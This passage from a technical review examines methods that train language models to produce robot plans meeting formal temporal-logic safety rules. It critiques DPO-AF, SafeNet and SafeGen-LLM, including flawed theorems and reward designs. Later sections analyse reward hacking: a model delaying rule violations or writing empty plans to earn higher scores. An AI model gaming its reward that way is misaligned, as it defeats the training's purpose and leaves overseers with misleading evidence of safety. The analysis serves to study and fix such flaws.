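2. A second prompt has the same model rewrite these steps using only the listed facts and actions.
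3. A parser reduces each rewritten step to verb phrases and keywords such as "if".
4. An algorithm called GLM2FSA, which members of the group published in 2022, builds a finite-state controller with one state per step. Each transition carries a condition on the facts and an action, which may be empty.

For the right turn, the answer of the model before fine-tuning comes down to these instructions:

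1. Observe the traffic light.
2. If the light is green, go straight.
3. Observe whether a car is coming from the left.
4. If no car is coming from the left, check for a pedestrian at the right.
5. If there is no pedestrian at the right, turn right.

The rewriting stage is necessary because a formula about "pedestrian at right" does not apply to a step about "people on the kerb". Rewriting can also introduce errors. Yang and colleagues rely on training to reduce these errors too, since an answer that the model translates badly will tend to break more rules and rank lower.

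### Combining the controller with a world model

The world model is also a finite-state machine. Each state is a combination of facts, so ten facts allow up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and the transitions record which states can follow which. The modeller keeps only the transitions that can happen in reality and drops any state left without one. For example, a traffic light with three colours has eight combinations of "on" and "off", but only three remain after this step.

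Yang and colleagues illustrate this with lights that change from red to green to yellow and back to red, but they list the transitions in reverse, from green to red, red to yellow and yellow to green. The error is harmless in an illustration, but a model checker could not catch it in use because it takes the world model as given. A cautious modeller can allow transitions from every state to every other, which avoids omitting any but makes the check take much more computation.

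The checker needs a single machine, so the method combines the two into a product automaton. Its states are pairs (p,q) of a world state p and a controller state q, with the transitions

$$(p,q)\to(p',q') \iff \delta_{\mathcal M}(p,p')=1 \;\text{ and }\; \delta_{\mathcal C}(q,\lambda(p),a,q')=1 \text{ for some action } a.$$

Here λ(p) is the set of facts that are true in p. The first condition requires that the world can change from p to p′, and the second that the controller, given λ(p), can take action a and move to q′. A controller with five states and a world with 1,024 states give at most 5,120 pairs, few enough for an exhaustive search. The vehicle's action does not appear in the first condition, so the lights and the other road users behave the same way whatever the vehicle does. The method also assumes that every action succeeds.

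Yang and colleagues used NuSMV, an existing model checker, and started the search from every possible world state with the controller at its first step. For a "never" rule, NuSMV looks for a single bad step, and for an "eventually" rule, it looks for a loop in which the required event never happens. If it finds one, it returns the run that breaks the rule, called a counterexample.

One of the rules for the right turn is

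$$\Box\big((\text{car from left}\vee\text{pedestrian at right})\to\neg\,\text{turn right}\big).$$

The five instructions above violate it. In the counterexample, the controller finds the road to the left clear, then checks for pedestrians. The light then turns red again and a car approaches from the left. The final instruction mentions only pedestrians, so the vehicle makes its right turn in front of the car. The instructions seem sensible, and Yang and colleagues argue that a human reader would hardly notice the gap.

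After fine-tuning, the model wrote three steps: observe the light, check for a car from the left and a pedestrian on the right, and turn right if there is neither. The instruction that triggers the turn now includes both conditions, and the controller meets all 15 rules.

This result depends on the product automaton placing an action in the same time step as the facts that triggered it, so that the vehicle looks and turns at the same instant. The NuSMV code in the paper's appendix instead sets the action one step after the observation. Read literally, that code would make even the fine-tuned controller fail the rule, because a car can arrive between the two steps. A real vehicle also takes time to react, so what the proof covers depends on the length of a step.

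### The driving experiments

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B with low-rank adaptation on about 3,000 preference pairs. In each pair, the preferred answer's controller met more of the 15 rules. This produces training data quickly because m answers to one prompt give up to m(m−1)/2 pairs, or up to 28 for eight answers.

The share of rules that the controllers met rose from 60% to 90%. The number of rules met increased for tasks both in and outside the training data. These percentages are averages over rules, so they are not comparable with a safe rate, which counts only plans that meet every rule. An average of 90% is 13.5 rules out of 15, which could mean that half of the controllers broke one rule, the other half broke two, and none met all 15.

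The team also ran controllers in Carla, a driving simulator, and recorded the facts and actions of each run. For each of the five rules for which they report results, a larger share of runs complied after fine-tuning. Since both kinds of test showed an improvement, they propose using simulation where no world model exists. The version that Yang, Bhatt and colleagues presented at the MLSys conference in 2024 also allows ranking by the share of simulated runs that comply. But a simulator only samples possible runs, and a limited number of them can easily miss the right-turn error, which appears only if a car arrives at one particular moment.

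The evidence for real roads is indirect. Yang and colleagues found that an object detector was about equally accurate on simulated and real images at each level of confidence. They conclude that the controllers transfer to real vehicles with the same degree of formal guarantee. This does not follow if the detector makes mistakes in both settings, because the proof assumes that the controller receives correct facts about the scene and so does not cover cases where the detector misses a pedestrian.

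### What a count of satisfied rules rewards

DPO-AF gives every rule the same weight. The table applies the paper's 15 formulas to three behaviours at a traffic light without a stop sign. The behaviours and counts are not from the paper. Apart from the fault described, each vehicle follows all the rules.

| Behaviour | Rules broken | Rules met |
|---|---|---|
| Turns right although a pedestrian is at the right | 1 | 14 |
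| Never moves | 2 | 13 |
| Turns right on red although a car is coming from the left | 3 | 12 |

The ranking places the vehicle that endangers a pedestrian above the one that stands still. It also gives much less weight to the danger to the pedestrian than to the danger from the car. Nobody chose these weights; they arise because three of the formulas happen to forbid a right turn on red in front of a car from the left, while only one forbids a right turn towards a pedestrian.

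Standing still is a problem here, as it was for the motionless robot on the grid, because a vehicle that never moves meets 12 of the 15 rules, or 80%, across all the driving scenarios together. It fails only the three that require the vehicle to move on eventually, two of them after a green light and one at a stop sign when no car is coming from either side. Before fine-tuning, the model's controllers met only 60% of the rules, fewer than a parked car would. At a junction without lights or stop signs, such as the wide median in the paper's examples, the parked car would meet all 15.

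Both of the fine-tuned model's printed answers make the turn, so nothing suggests that it learned to park. But parking would have lowered the count of satisfied rules only slightly, and none of the 15 rules requires the vehicle to complete the task in the prompt. Given the prompt "turn right", a controller that goes straight at every green light could satisfy all 15. The paper's appendix includes a sample rule that the vehicle must turn left again and again, which would help for left-turn tasks, but it is not among the 15.

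The paper's left-turn example shows a milder effect. Before fine-tuning, the model's steps included waiting for oncoming traffic to clear after the left-turn light turned green. After fine-tuning, the steps are to turn as soon as the light is green. The resulting controller passes every rule. The rules forbid turning in front of an oncoming car only when the left-turn light is not green. Another rule forbids turning left while a car is coming from the left, whatever the light shows. The controller does not check for such a car, so it can pass only if the world model rules out a car from the left while the left-turn light is green. Such a model would leave out drivers who run red lights.

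A developer can avoid the worst of these effects by ranking plans by safety first. A plan that breaks a safety rule then ranks below any plan that breaks none, and progress matters only between equally safe plans. Two plans that leave the car parked would still tie, so the rules also need to require completing the task.

### Supervised training on verified programs

The same group at the University of Texas at Austin later dropped the ranking and trained the model only on programs that met every rule. In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024) have the model write these programs, which call the robot's functions, such as one that reports whether a pedestrian is in view and one that sends a driving speed to the wheels.

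A standard parser first turns the program into an abstract syntax tree, which records how its statements nest. An "if" statement, for example, has one branch for its condition and others for the code that depends on it. Fixed conversion rules turn each keyword and its branches into a small automaton, and the algorithm joins these into one automaton for the program. Each function corresponds to a fact or an action, so, unlike DPO-AF, the method doesn't need a language model to rewrite the answer in a fixed vocabulary. The conversion fails on program structures that have no rule.

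The world model takes the cautious option and lets every combination of facts follow every other. A pedestrian may therefore appear or vanish at any step. For a small outdoor robot, the main rule was

$$\Box(\text{pedestrian}\to\bigcirc\,\neg\,\text{publish velocity}),$$

where "publish velocity" is the command to drive. The "next" operator leaves one step between the observation and the action.

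GPT-4o-mini wrote two programs for a right turn at a 90-degree intersection. The first stopped for a pedestrian and then drove on without checking for pedestrians again, and the model checker returned a run in which a second pedestrian arrives after the stop. The second program passed verification. Yang and colleagues ran both on the real robot, and the first did drive with a pedestrian in view.

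In another example, an indoor robot had to fetch a backpack from a lounge and could ask for help only if both a person and the backpack were in the room. One program had the robot ask a person to hand over the backpack and, if the answer was "no", ask the next person without checking that the backpack was still there. The error matters only if someone takes the backpack between the two requests, which would happen in few trial runs.

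The team collected 100 training pairs, each consisting of a driving task and a verified program. They used ordinary supervised fine-tuning with three rules: do not drive in the step after seeing a pedestrian, do not drive in the step after seeing a car, and do not stop in the step after seeing a stop sign with no pedestrian or car present. They report that training took less than five minutes on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor. It is unclear how this could apply to GPT-4o-mini, the only model they name, since OpenAI has not released its weights.

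Under the all-or-nothing test, a program that endangers a pedestrian can no longer enter the training data by satisfying the other rules. But the test still rewards inaction. All three rules forbid an action under some condition, so an empty program, which neither drives nor stops, satisfies them all. The four rules for the other robots have the same form. An empty program would therefore score 100% in every quantitative test in the paper, because these tests measure whether a program follows the rules, not whether it completes the task.

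On new driving tasks for the same robot, fine-tuning increased the probability of a compliant program by over 50%, to nearly 100%. Giving the original model one example in its prompt worked equally well. Yang and colleagues recommend fine-tuning where nobody can supply such an example. But their procedure has to find 100 verified programs before training, any of which could serve as the prompt example instead. Fine-tuning still shortens each prompt, which may matter for a robot that queries the model constantly, but the experiment gives little reason to prefer it for safety.

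The result on other robots is more interesting because the training data came from the outdoor robot. The tests covered the backpack task and a search task for a robot dog, with different functions and rules. Compliance rose by 30% on average. Each task had only 20 programs, so the measured rates are noisy. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage points. The paper also describes the backpack rule as new in the text but lists it among the training rules in a figure caption.

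Yang and colleagues claim that training helps with tasks "in any robot system", but two tasks are too few to support such a broad claim. The data fit a narrower explanation, which is that the model learned to check the sensors just before acting. Nearly all the rules reward this behavior, and it can transfer from one robot to another.

### Joining verified plans into longer ones

Long tasks produce large automata, so Yang and colleagues want to verify short plans once and then combine them freely. Their theorem for this covers safety properties, which are rules whose violation always shows after finitely many steps. The beginning of a run that has already broken such a rule is called a bad prefix, and no continuation can repair it.

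Let 𝒫₁ and 𝒫₂ be the product automata of two plans, with L₁ and L₂ giving the facts and actions at each state. To run one plan after the other, the construction adds a set T* of transitions from states of 𝒫₁ to initial states of 𝒫₂. The theorem states that the combined automaton satisfies the safety property P_safe if two conditions hold:

- Both 𝒫₁ and 𝒫₂ satisfy P_safe on their own.
- For every prefix ψ̂ that is not bad, and every transition (q,q′) in T*,

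$$\hat\psi\,L_1(q)\,L_2(q')\notin\text{BadPref}(P_{\text{safe}}).$$

The second condition is that, after any acceptable history, the robot must be able to go through the last step of the first plan and then the opening step of the second without breaking the rule.

The following test of the theorem is this report's own. Suppose a robot may use its drill at most once:

$$\Box(\text{drill}\to\bigcirc\,\Box\,\neg\,\text{drill}).$$

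A limit of one drilling step per plan is a safety property, and its bad prefixes are those with two or more drilling steps. For example, two identical plans might each move into position, drill for one step and retract, with only the middle step labeled "drill".

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | First | First | First | Second | Second | Second |
| Action | Move | Drill | Retract | Move | Drill | Retract |
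| Drilling steps so far | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Each plan drills once, so each passes on its own. The junction runs from "retract" to "move", and neither step uses the drill. Adding them to a history with at most one drilling step still leaves at most one, so the second condition also holds. But the combined plan drills twice and breaks the rule at step 5, so the theorem is false as stated.

The proof fails at the second plan. It shows that the run is acceptable up to and including the junction and that the second plan contains no bad prefix, but this does not imply that the whole run contains none. The check of the second plan started with an unused drill, whereas in the combined run the robot has already drilled once.

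The argument does work for rules that concern only single steps or pairs of adjacent steps. Every adjacent pair in the combined run lies either inside one of the two plans, where the separate checks cover it, or at the junction, where the second condition covers it. If all of these pairs comply, the combined run does too.

All seven rules in Yang and colleagues' experiments are of this kind. Six link an observation to the next action, and the backpack rule concerns a single step. The error in the theorem therefore does not affect their demonstration, in which the outdoor robot completed a long drive of verified manoeuvres. The junction condition still matters there, but their statement that verified plans stay safe in any order omits it. If the first manoeuvre ends with a pedestrian in view and the second begins by driving, the combination breaks the pedestrian rule even though each manoeuvre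 is safe on its own.

A sound method for other rules would carry each rule's state from one plan to the next, much as a reward machine carries its own. An automaton for the drill rule has three states: not used, used once, and failed. Checking the second plan from "used once" reveals the violation. For a rule with k automaton states, a developer would check each plan from at most k starting states and record the states in which it can end. This is usually far less work than verifying every possible sequence of plans.

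In the abstract of the paper's November 2025 revision, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues still state that "any arbitrary combination" of verified programs satisfies the safety specifications, which is false for the drill rule. They also base the training on the theorem. The model learns only to write safe components, which they say halves the training time compared with training on full programs. A developer whose rules limit how often or in what order things may happen would still have to verify the assembled program.

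## SafeNet: training on trajectories scored by signal temporal logic

*SafeNet* scores each answer with STL, whereas DPO-AF counts the rules that a controller meets. Wang and colleagues use the scores first to select correct answers for SFT and then to rank pairs of answers for DPO.

Wang and colleagues at Syracuse University and the University of Notre Dame published the paper at the 2026 IEEE International Conference on Robotics and Automation. The conference ran from 1 to 5 June in Vienna, according to Tang (2026), in *USC @ ICRA 2026*. The paper uses models from 2024, so the experiments may be considerably older than the publication.

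### The scoring rule

The scorer splits a specification at each "and" and computes the robustness ρ_k of every part k. If the trajectory violates a part, a fixed low value r_lo replaces that part's robustness, and the scorer adds up the parts. A trajectory that satisfies every part gets a fixed top score r_up instead of a sum:

$$R(S)=\begin{cases} r_{\text{up}} & \text{if } \rho_k\ge 0 \text{ for every } k,\\[2pt] \sum_k r_k & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad r_k=\begin{cases}\rho_k & \text{if } \rho_k\ge 0,\\ r_{\text{lo}} & \text{if } \rho_k<0.\end{cases}$$

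Wang and colleagues describe this rule in words, with a four-part example, but do not give values for r_lo and r_up. They built a scorer for ordering tasks, such as stacking blocks, and extended an existing tool, Argus, for numerical positions by adding an "eventually" operator that accepts a time window.

Every safe trajectory receives the same maximum score, so training does not favor paths that stay farther from obstacles over paths that barely clear them. This could matter when the robot's exact position is uncertain.

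The table below applies the rule to the small grid task, using the half-cell encoding from the discussion of robustness. The calculation is not from the paper and assumes that satisfied parts keep their full robustness.

| Trajectory | Inside the grid and off the obstacle | At the goal at steps 8–10 | Not at the goal before step 8 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour, enter the goal at step 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | r_up |
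| Stay at (3,1) throughout | 0.5 | r_lo | 2.5 | r_lo + 3 |
| Detour, enter the goal at step 11 | 0.5 | r_lo | 0.5 | r_lo + 1 |
| Through the obstacle, enter at step 8 | r_lo | 0.5 | 0.5 | r_lo + 1 |
| Through the obstacle, enter at step 3 and stay | r_lo | 0.5 | r_lo | 2r_lo + 0.5 |

Plain robustness ranks the motionless robot below the one that hits the obstacle, and this rule reverses that order. However, a robot that takes the safe detour but arrives one step late now ties with the one that hits the obstacle, and both rank below the motionless robot.

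The fixed penalty does not reflect how close the late robot came to meeting the deadline. The motionless robot gets a large margin on the rule against arriving early only because it is far from the goal. Capping the score of each satisfied part would remove this bonus. Penalizing collisions more than lateness would then separate the other two trajectories.

### Generating the problems

In the block task, the robot stacks three to nine lettered blocks. Each letter is also a variable that stays at 0 until the robot places that block, so rules about height can be written as rules about time. For example, (A = 0) 𝒰 (C ≠ 0) requires the robot to place C before A, which puts A higher in the stack. In one printed problem with six blocks, A must be above C, D must not be at the bottom, and E must be above D. The stack C, B, A, D, F, E, from bottom to top, is one of several solutions.

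Wang and colleagues generate each problem by drawing a random final stack and then writing rules that it satisfies, which guarantees that every problem has a solution. Some rules fix a block's position, others exclude a position, and most compare a block's position with a number or with another block's.

The grid maps have sizes from 7 to 15 and up to six obstacles. The robot, goal and obstacles get random positions that do not overlap. The program computes t_min, the smallest number of steps to the goal. It then draws the earliest permitted arrival time from 0 to t_min and the deadline from t_min upwards.

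If Wang and colleagues followed this procedure as printed, the shortest collision-free path always takes exactly t_min steps and so arrives inside the time window. A route finder that ignored the timing rules would therefore solve every problem, and the test would measure obstacle avoidance rather than the ability to follow those rules.

The paper's examples don't fit the procedure. On the grid with coordinates from 0 to 3, no starting cell is more than five steps from the goal, yet the robot is not allowed to reach it before step 8. In another example, the robot waits one cell from the goal until step 5. Either the printed procedure contains a mistake or the examples come from a different setting. The test results can be evidence of temporal reasoning only if many test problems required the robot to wait.

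Wang and colleagues used the Claude Prompt Generator to turn their draft prompt into a template, which their system fills in with the details of each problem. The system also varies the wording of the training prompts. For example, it may call a bag of blocks a sack, call the robot a drone, or write coordinates as (i, j) instead of (x, y).

### From answers to training pairs

| | Block task | Grid task |
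|---|---|---|
| Environments for SFT | 512 | 2,048 |
| Environments for DPO | 2,047 | 8,192 |
| Environments for testing | 512 | 1,536 |
| Examples for SFT | 5,102 | 752 |
| Collected answers for DPO | 21,354 | 284,203 |
| Pairs for DPO | 85,439 | 753,558 |

The grid task has few SFT examples because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general language model from Anthropic, wrote the candidate paths and many of them broke a rule. If it wrote one path per map, only 37% passed the scorer. The remaining examples probably overrepresent easy maps, since they include no maps on which Claude failed. An ordinary search algorithm could have found a correct path for every solvable map.

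For DPO on the grid, Wang and colleagues collected paths from two Claude and two Mistral models that they had not fine-tuned, added random modifications, and kept the bad paths too. With 1.2 passes through the data and eight pairs per update, DPO comes to about 113,000 updates, compared with 564 for SFT. Its learning rate is 3,750 times lower than SFT's.

SafeNet pairs safe answers with unsafe and invalid ones, invalid answers with unsafe ones, and unsafe answers with each other according to their scores. The paper's account of DPO describes the preferred answer in every pair as safe, but the last two kinds of pair contain no safe answer.

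The numbers for the block task show how common the exceptions are. For each problem, Wang and colleagues sampled up to three safe, four unsafe and four invalid answers. A full set produces these pairs:

| Pair | Number |
|---|---|
| Safe and unsafe | 12 |
| Safe and invalid | 12 |
| Invalid and unsafe | 16 |
| Unsafe and unsafe | 6 |
| Total | 46 |

The average is 41.7 pairs per problem, so most problems came close to the full set of 46. In a full set, 22 pairs contain no safe answer. These pairs are not necessarily harmful, because safe answers are still preferred to all others, but they mean that almost half of the comparisons only rank bad answers against each other.

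The exact STL score matters only in the six pairs (13%) that compare two unsafe answers. A simpler checker that sorts answers into the three categories could produce the other 40. Wang and colleagues did not train a model without those six pairs, so their results do not show whether graded scores work better than the categories alone.

They also do not state which answer is preferred when one is invalid and the other is unsafe, a choice that affects 16 of the 46 pairs. Preferring the unsafe path may help the model learn, because that path at least uses the right format and legal moves. But preferring the invalid answer is safer in use, because a robot can carry out an unsafe path, whereas it will normally reject an unreadable one.

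### Results on the block task

Wang and colleagues tested only Mistral-7B on this task, with 512 problems. An answer is invalid if it has the wrong format, omits a block or uses a block twice.

| Stage | Safe | Unsafe | Invalid | Safe rate | Safe share of valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6 | 31 | 475 | 1.17% | 16.2% |
| After SFT | 454 | 56 | 2 | 88.67% | 89.0% |
| After SFT and DPO | 469 | 29 | 14 | 91.60% | 94.2% |

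The original model failed mainly because it rarely produced a complete stack in the required format. The last column excludes these failures. A random order of the six blocks in the printed problem has a one in six (16.7%) chance of satisfying the problem's three rules, which is close to the original model's 16.2%. The match may be a coincidence because the test problems vary in size and difficulty, but it gives no evidence that the model used the rules before SFT, whereas it clearly used them afterward.

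SFT produced 448 of the 463 additional safe plans. DPO then cut unsafe plans from 56 to 29 but raised invalid plans from 2 to 14. The net gain of 15 safe plans is small enough that chance could explain much of it. For a robot that refuses invalid plans, the drop in unsafe plans matters more than the rise in the share of safe plans.

If the training pairs ranked invalid answers above unsafe ones, that would explain why invalid plans became more common. But DPO reduced the number of invalid answers in all five models on the grid tasks, which does not support this explanation.

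### Results on the grid

The main comparison uses 512 small maps of sizes 7 to 9, with at most two obstacles. In the last two columns, the first number is the count after SFT and the second is the count after DPO.

| Model | Safe rate before fine-tuning | After SFT | After SFT and DPO | Unsafe paths | Invalid paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.17% | 67.38% | 85.74% | 88 → 37 | 79 → 36 |
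| Mistral-Nemo | 2.15% | 68.36% | 87.70% | 101 → 30 | 61 → 33 |
| Mistral-Small | 7.23% | 72.07% | 90.63% | 87 → 22 | 56 → 26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.78% | 43.95% | 47.46% | 207 → 194 | 80 → 75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.37% | 71.09% | 88.09% | 83 → 29 | 65 → 32 |

DPO helped much more on the grid than on the blocks, possibly because SFT had only 752 examples on the grid and left more to improve. It added between 87 and 99 safe paths for four of the models.

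Llama-3.2-3B is the exception, with only 18 more safe paths. It wrote legal moves in about 85% of its answers but still broke a rule in 194 of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the smaller models became competitive after fine-tuning. This is true of Mistral-7B, which finished five percentage points behind the best model, but not of Llama-3.2-3B. The experiment included only one model of that size, so it cannot show whether size or some other property limited Llama-3.2-3B's performance.

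The headline figure of 90.63% applies only to small maps. Wang and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B on two harder levels:

| Level | Map size | Obstacles | Safe | Unsafe | Invalid | Safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7–9 | 0–2 | 439 | 37 | 36 | 85.7% |
| Medium | 10–12 | 3–4 | 334 | 140 | 38 | 65.2% |
| Large | 13–15 | 5–6 | 286 | 188 | 38 | 55.9% |

The model can still write legal paths on large maps, since invalid paths hardly increase, but unsafe paths, which break the rules, increase fivefold. The training maps covered the same range of sizes and obstacle counts, so the model does worse even on the kind of map it trained on. Wang and colleagues suggest that versions without 4-bit compression, which stores the model's weights at low precision, might do better, but they did not test any.

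### An unexplained gap in the rank study

Wang and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B on small maps at different LoRA ranks, where the rank is the width of the thin matrices that fine-tuning adjusts. They report that the safe rate rose from 45.61% at rank 4 to 58.40% at rank 32. The gains they state imply rates of 51.86% at rank 8 and 55.66% at rank 16.

The main experiment also used rank 16, with the same model and level, and reached 85.74%. SFT alone, without DPO, reached 67.38%, which is nine points above the best result in the rank study. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

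The test itself seems to have been different, because no whole number of successes out of 512 gives 45.61%, while 467 out of 1,024 does, and 531 out of 1,024 gives the 51.86% at rank 8. The study may have used a larger test set or averaged two runs, and it may also have used less training data. Some unreported difference shifted the result by 30 points at rank 16, more than twice the effect of raising the rank from 4 to 32. Higher ranks still seem to help, with diminishing returns, but the study's safe rates are not comparable with those of the main experiment.

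### Flexibility and formal precision

Wang and colleagues write that SafeNet keeps a model adaptable while "ensuring compliance with formal safety requirements". The evidence for adaptability is limited. The model handles new maps and new rules of a familiar kind, but they never train a model on one of the two tasks and test it on the other.

The claim about precision is harder to defend. The scorer applies the formulas exactly, but only to the training data, and the trained model only receives them in its prompt. Compliance is not ensured, since Mistral-Small produced 22 unsafe paths and Mistral-7B produced 188 on large maps.

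Running the scorer on each answer before the robot moves would have blocked those paths, if the scorer and the map were correct. The robot would then have no plan until the model tried again or another planner took over. This would happen on 44% of the large-map problems, including those with invalid answers.

Using one scorer throughout also means that if it accepts an unsafe path, the error can enter the training data and go unnoticed in the test. The printed robustness rules could cause such an error, as the path through the obstacle showed. A second checker that only compares each cell of the path with the list of obstacles would reveal it.

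Fanxin Kong, who co-wrote SafeNet, has also worked on *SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026), a system that checks answers at planning time. A language model translates the user's constraints into formulas, and a verifier checks each proposed plan against them. If the plan fails, the system gives the model feedback on which steps complied, which did not and why, and requests a completely new plan. It repeats this until a plan passes or it reaches a limit on attempts. The check depends on a correct translation, because a plan can satisfy a formula that does not express what the user meant. SafePilot's documentation lists a 2024 conference paper on this approach, two years before SafeNet appeared.

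Kong also worked on SafeGen-LLM, in which Fan and colleagues replace the fixed pairs with plans that the model writes during training. They combine their model with SafePilot but do not compare it with SafeNet. Their Mistral-7B solved 82% of its block problems, while SafeNet scored 91.60%. The two scores are not directly comparable, because SafeGen-LLM's plans had to include the steps for picking up and putting down individual blocks, while SafeNet's had to list only an order.

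There is also no direct comparison with DPO-AF. Wang and colleagues criticize DPO-AF for requiring specifications to be split by hand, although Yang and colleagues call the method fully automated.

No independent group appears to have replicated SafeNet. The paper contains no link to code or data, so outsiders cannot easily check the arrival times in the test problems or find the cause of the gap in the rank study.

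## Reinforcement learning with a plan validator as the reward

SafeNet's preference pairs were fixed before DPO began, so they could not reflect later changes in the model. On the block task, 28 of the 46 pairs in a full set contained an invalid answer, a mistake the model rarely made after SFT (2 of 512 test answers).

Online reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO instead score plans from the latest version of the model, so training addresses its current mistakes. Once the model has learned the output format, the scores depend on the faults that remain in each plan, such as lifting a block from under another one. However, the checker has to run throughout training, and the model learns only from plans it can already produce.

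Fan and colleagues train SafeGen-LLM in this way. Their checker is VAL, a long-established program that validates PDDL plans.

### What VAL checks

Every PDDL action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, which change the world. According to *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025), VAL checks the preconditions of each action in turn, then checks whether the final state meets the goal. For a PDDL3 problem, it also checks whether the whole plan satisfies the constraints. One pass through the plan is enough, as it was on the grid, because the plan is a fixed sequence and nothing else in the modeled world moves.

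*ProtoReasoning* (2025) checks plans with the validator VAL instead of comparing them with a stored solution, because VAL accepts any correct plan. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), by contrast, teaches the model to write the plan in the training data, even when another plan is equally good.

### Building the training problems

SafeGen-LLM covers four planning domains, each with its own kind of safety rule:

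- In Blocksworld, a robot arm restacks blocks. One rule requires block b1 to be on the table at some point before block b2 is.
- In Ferry, a ferry carries cars between locations. It must visit certain locations before it delivers each car.
- In Grippers, a robot with two grippers carries objects between rooms. One gripper may never carry anything.
- In Spanner, a worker collects spanners and tightens nuts. Nut 2 must not be tight before nut 1, and the worker may enter the tool shed at most once.

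The Blocksworld and Ferry rules use the PDDL3 operator "sometime-before". For two facts p and q, it requires q to hold at some step before p first does. In LTL this is

$$\Box\,\neg p\;\vee\;\big(\neg p\;\mathcal{U}\;(q\wedge\neg p)\big).$$

A plan in which p never happens satisfies the rule, so once again only the goal prevents the robot from doing nothing.

A generator produces problems without safety rules. Fan and colleagues remove equivalent problems and use a classical planner to confirm that the rest have solutions. They then add the rules and solve the new problems with OPTIC, a planner that handles PDDL3 constraints. They keep only the solutions that VAL accepts. The model therefore trains only on problems that a classical planner can solve.

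The paper is inconsistent about the number of problems. In the main text, each domain has 1,000, half for SFT and half for GRPO. In the appendix, each has 500, all used in both stages. If the appendix is correct, the model has already trained on a correct answer to every problem when GRPO begins, so GRPO may partly reinforce memorized plans.

### A ladder of five outcomes

After SFT, the model goes through 1,000 GRPO updates and writes eight plans for each problem. VAL's output places every plan in one of five categories. Success and unreadable output earn fixed rewards. Each of the other three categories k has an interval from r_k⁻ to r_k⁺, and the plan's progress ρ determines its position in that interval:

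$$r=r_k^-+(r_k^+-r_k^-)\,\rho,\qquad
\rho=\begin{cases}t_v/L_{\text{ref}} & \text{for a safety or precondition violation},\\ n_{\text{sat}}/n_{\text{total}} & \text{for a missed goal}.\end{cases}$$

Here t_v is the step of the first violation, L_ref is the length of OPTIC's solution, n_total is the number of facts in the goal, and n_sat is the number of those facts that the plan achieves.

The next table gives an example with one group of five invented plans, using the intervals from Fan and colleagues. OPTIC's solution has 10 steps, and the goal has four facts.

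| Outcome | Reward interval | Example plan | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable | −1 | Names an action that does not exist | −1.00 | −0.71 |
| Unsafe | −0.9 to −0.6 | Breaks a rule at step 5 | −0.75 | −0.46 |
| Impossible action | −0.6 to −0.3 | Lifts a covered block at step 5 | −0.45 | −0.16 |
| Goal missed | −0.4 to −0.1 | Safe, achieves two of the four facts | −0.25 | +0.04 |
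| Success | 1 | Safe, achieves all four facts | 1.00 | +1.29 |

The mean reward is −0.29, and subtracting it from each plan's reward gives that plan's advantage. Training makes the successful plan much more likely and the unreadable one much less likely. It also makes the plan that misses the goal slightly more likely, because its reward is above the mean.

Without the successful plan, the mean would fall to about −0.61, giving the plan with the impossible action an advantage of +0.16 and the one that misses the goal +0.36. A reward that only separated success from failure would give all four plans the same score, and the model would learn nothing from them. The main benefit of the ladder on hard problems is that the model can still improve when none of its eight plans succeeds.

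The actual training run probably differed from this calculation, because the paper's list of settings includes a drift penalty that its printed formula omits.

### Progress and reward hacking

Fan and colleagues measure a plan's progress by dividing the step at which it breaks a rule by the length of the reference solution. Dividing by the length of the model's own plan would invite reward hacking, in which the model earns a higher reward without doing the task better. A plan consisting of a single unsafe action would break the rule at step 1 of 1, which would count as 100% progress. With the 10-step reference solution in the example, the same plan counts as only 10% progress.

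This removes the incentive to write short plans but leaves an incentive to delay violations, because the formula measures how long the plan stayed legal rather than how much of the task it completed. A robot could pick up a block and put it back four times, then break a rule at step 9, and the plan would score −0.63. A plan that works toward the goal and breaks the rule at step 5 would score −0.75. The formula also has no upper limit, so a violation at step 20 of a 10-step problem would give a progress value of 2. Fan and colleagues state that progress lies between 0 and 1, which suggests that their program caps it.

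They also require that the intervals not overlap, so that how far a plan gets never outweighs how it fails. Their printed values break this requirement. A plan with an impossible action at step 9 scores −0.33, higher than a safe plan that achieves none of the goal facts, which scores −0.40.

The lowest levels of a tiered reward need particular care. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) also combines GRPO with VAL, but gives −0.1 for an impossible action and 0 for unreadable output. If seven plans in a group contain an impossible action and the eighth is unreadable, only the unreadable one has a positive advantage. SafeGen-LLM avoids this by giving unreadable output the lowest reward.

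An empty plan is another possible exploit. It breaks no "never" rule and contains no impossible action, so if the program accepts it as readable, it earns at least −0.4 in SafeGen-LLM. Suppose a model's attempts either succeed or earn the −0.75 of the unsafe plan above. With a success probability p, attempting the task is worth more than an empty plan if

$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)(-0.75)>-0.4,\qquad\text{that is, if } p>0.2.$$

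A model that almost never succeeds would get a higher reward by writing nothing, which is another reason to run SFT first. After SFT, Fan and colleagues' models solved at least half of the test problems in every domain. Missed goals became rarer during GRPO, so there is no sign that the models learned to do nothing.

### Ranking unsafe plans below impossible ones

Fan and colleagues give safety violations a lower reward than impossible actions because a safety rule is an explicit requirement, while a failed precondition is a local mistake that need not lead to an unsafe state. This ranking is reasonable for a robot that receives plans without a further check, because the robot can carry out an unsafe action but not an impossible one, such as lifting a block that has another on top.

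The ranking can also favor plans that fail early. A plan whose first action is impossible scores −0.57, while a plan with nine legal steps toward the goal and a violation at the ninth scores −0.63. If a group contains only these two kinds of plan, GRPO reinforces the kind that fails at the first action.

A model can lower its rate of safety violations by producing more impossible plans, so a drop in unsafe plans is informative only if impossible actions also become rarer.

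### Results of SafeGen-LLM

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Llama-8B on all four domains together and tested them on 50 problems per domain. In the last two columns, the first number is the percentage after SFT and the second is the percentage after GRPO.

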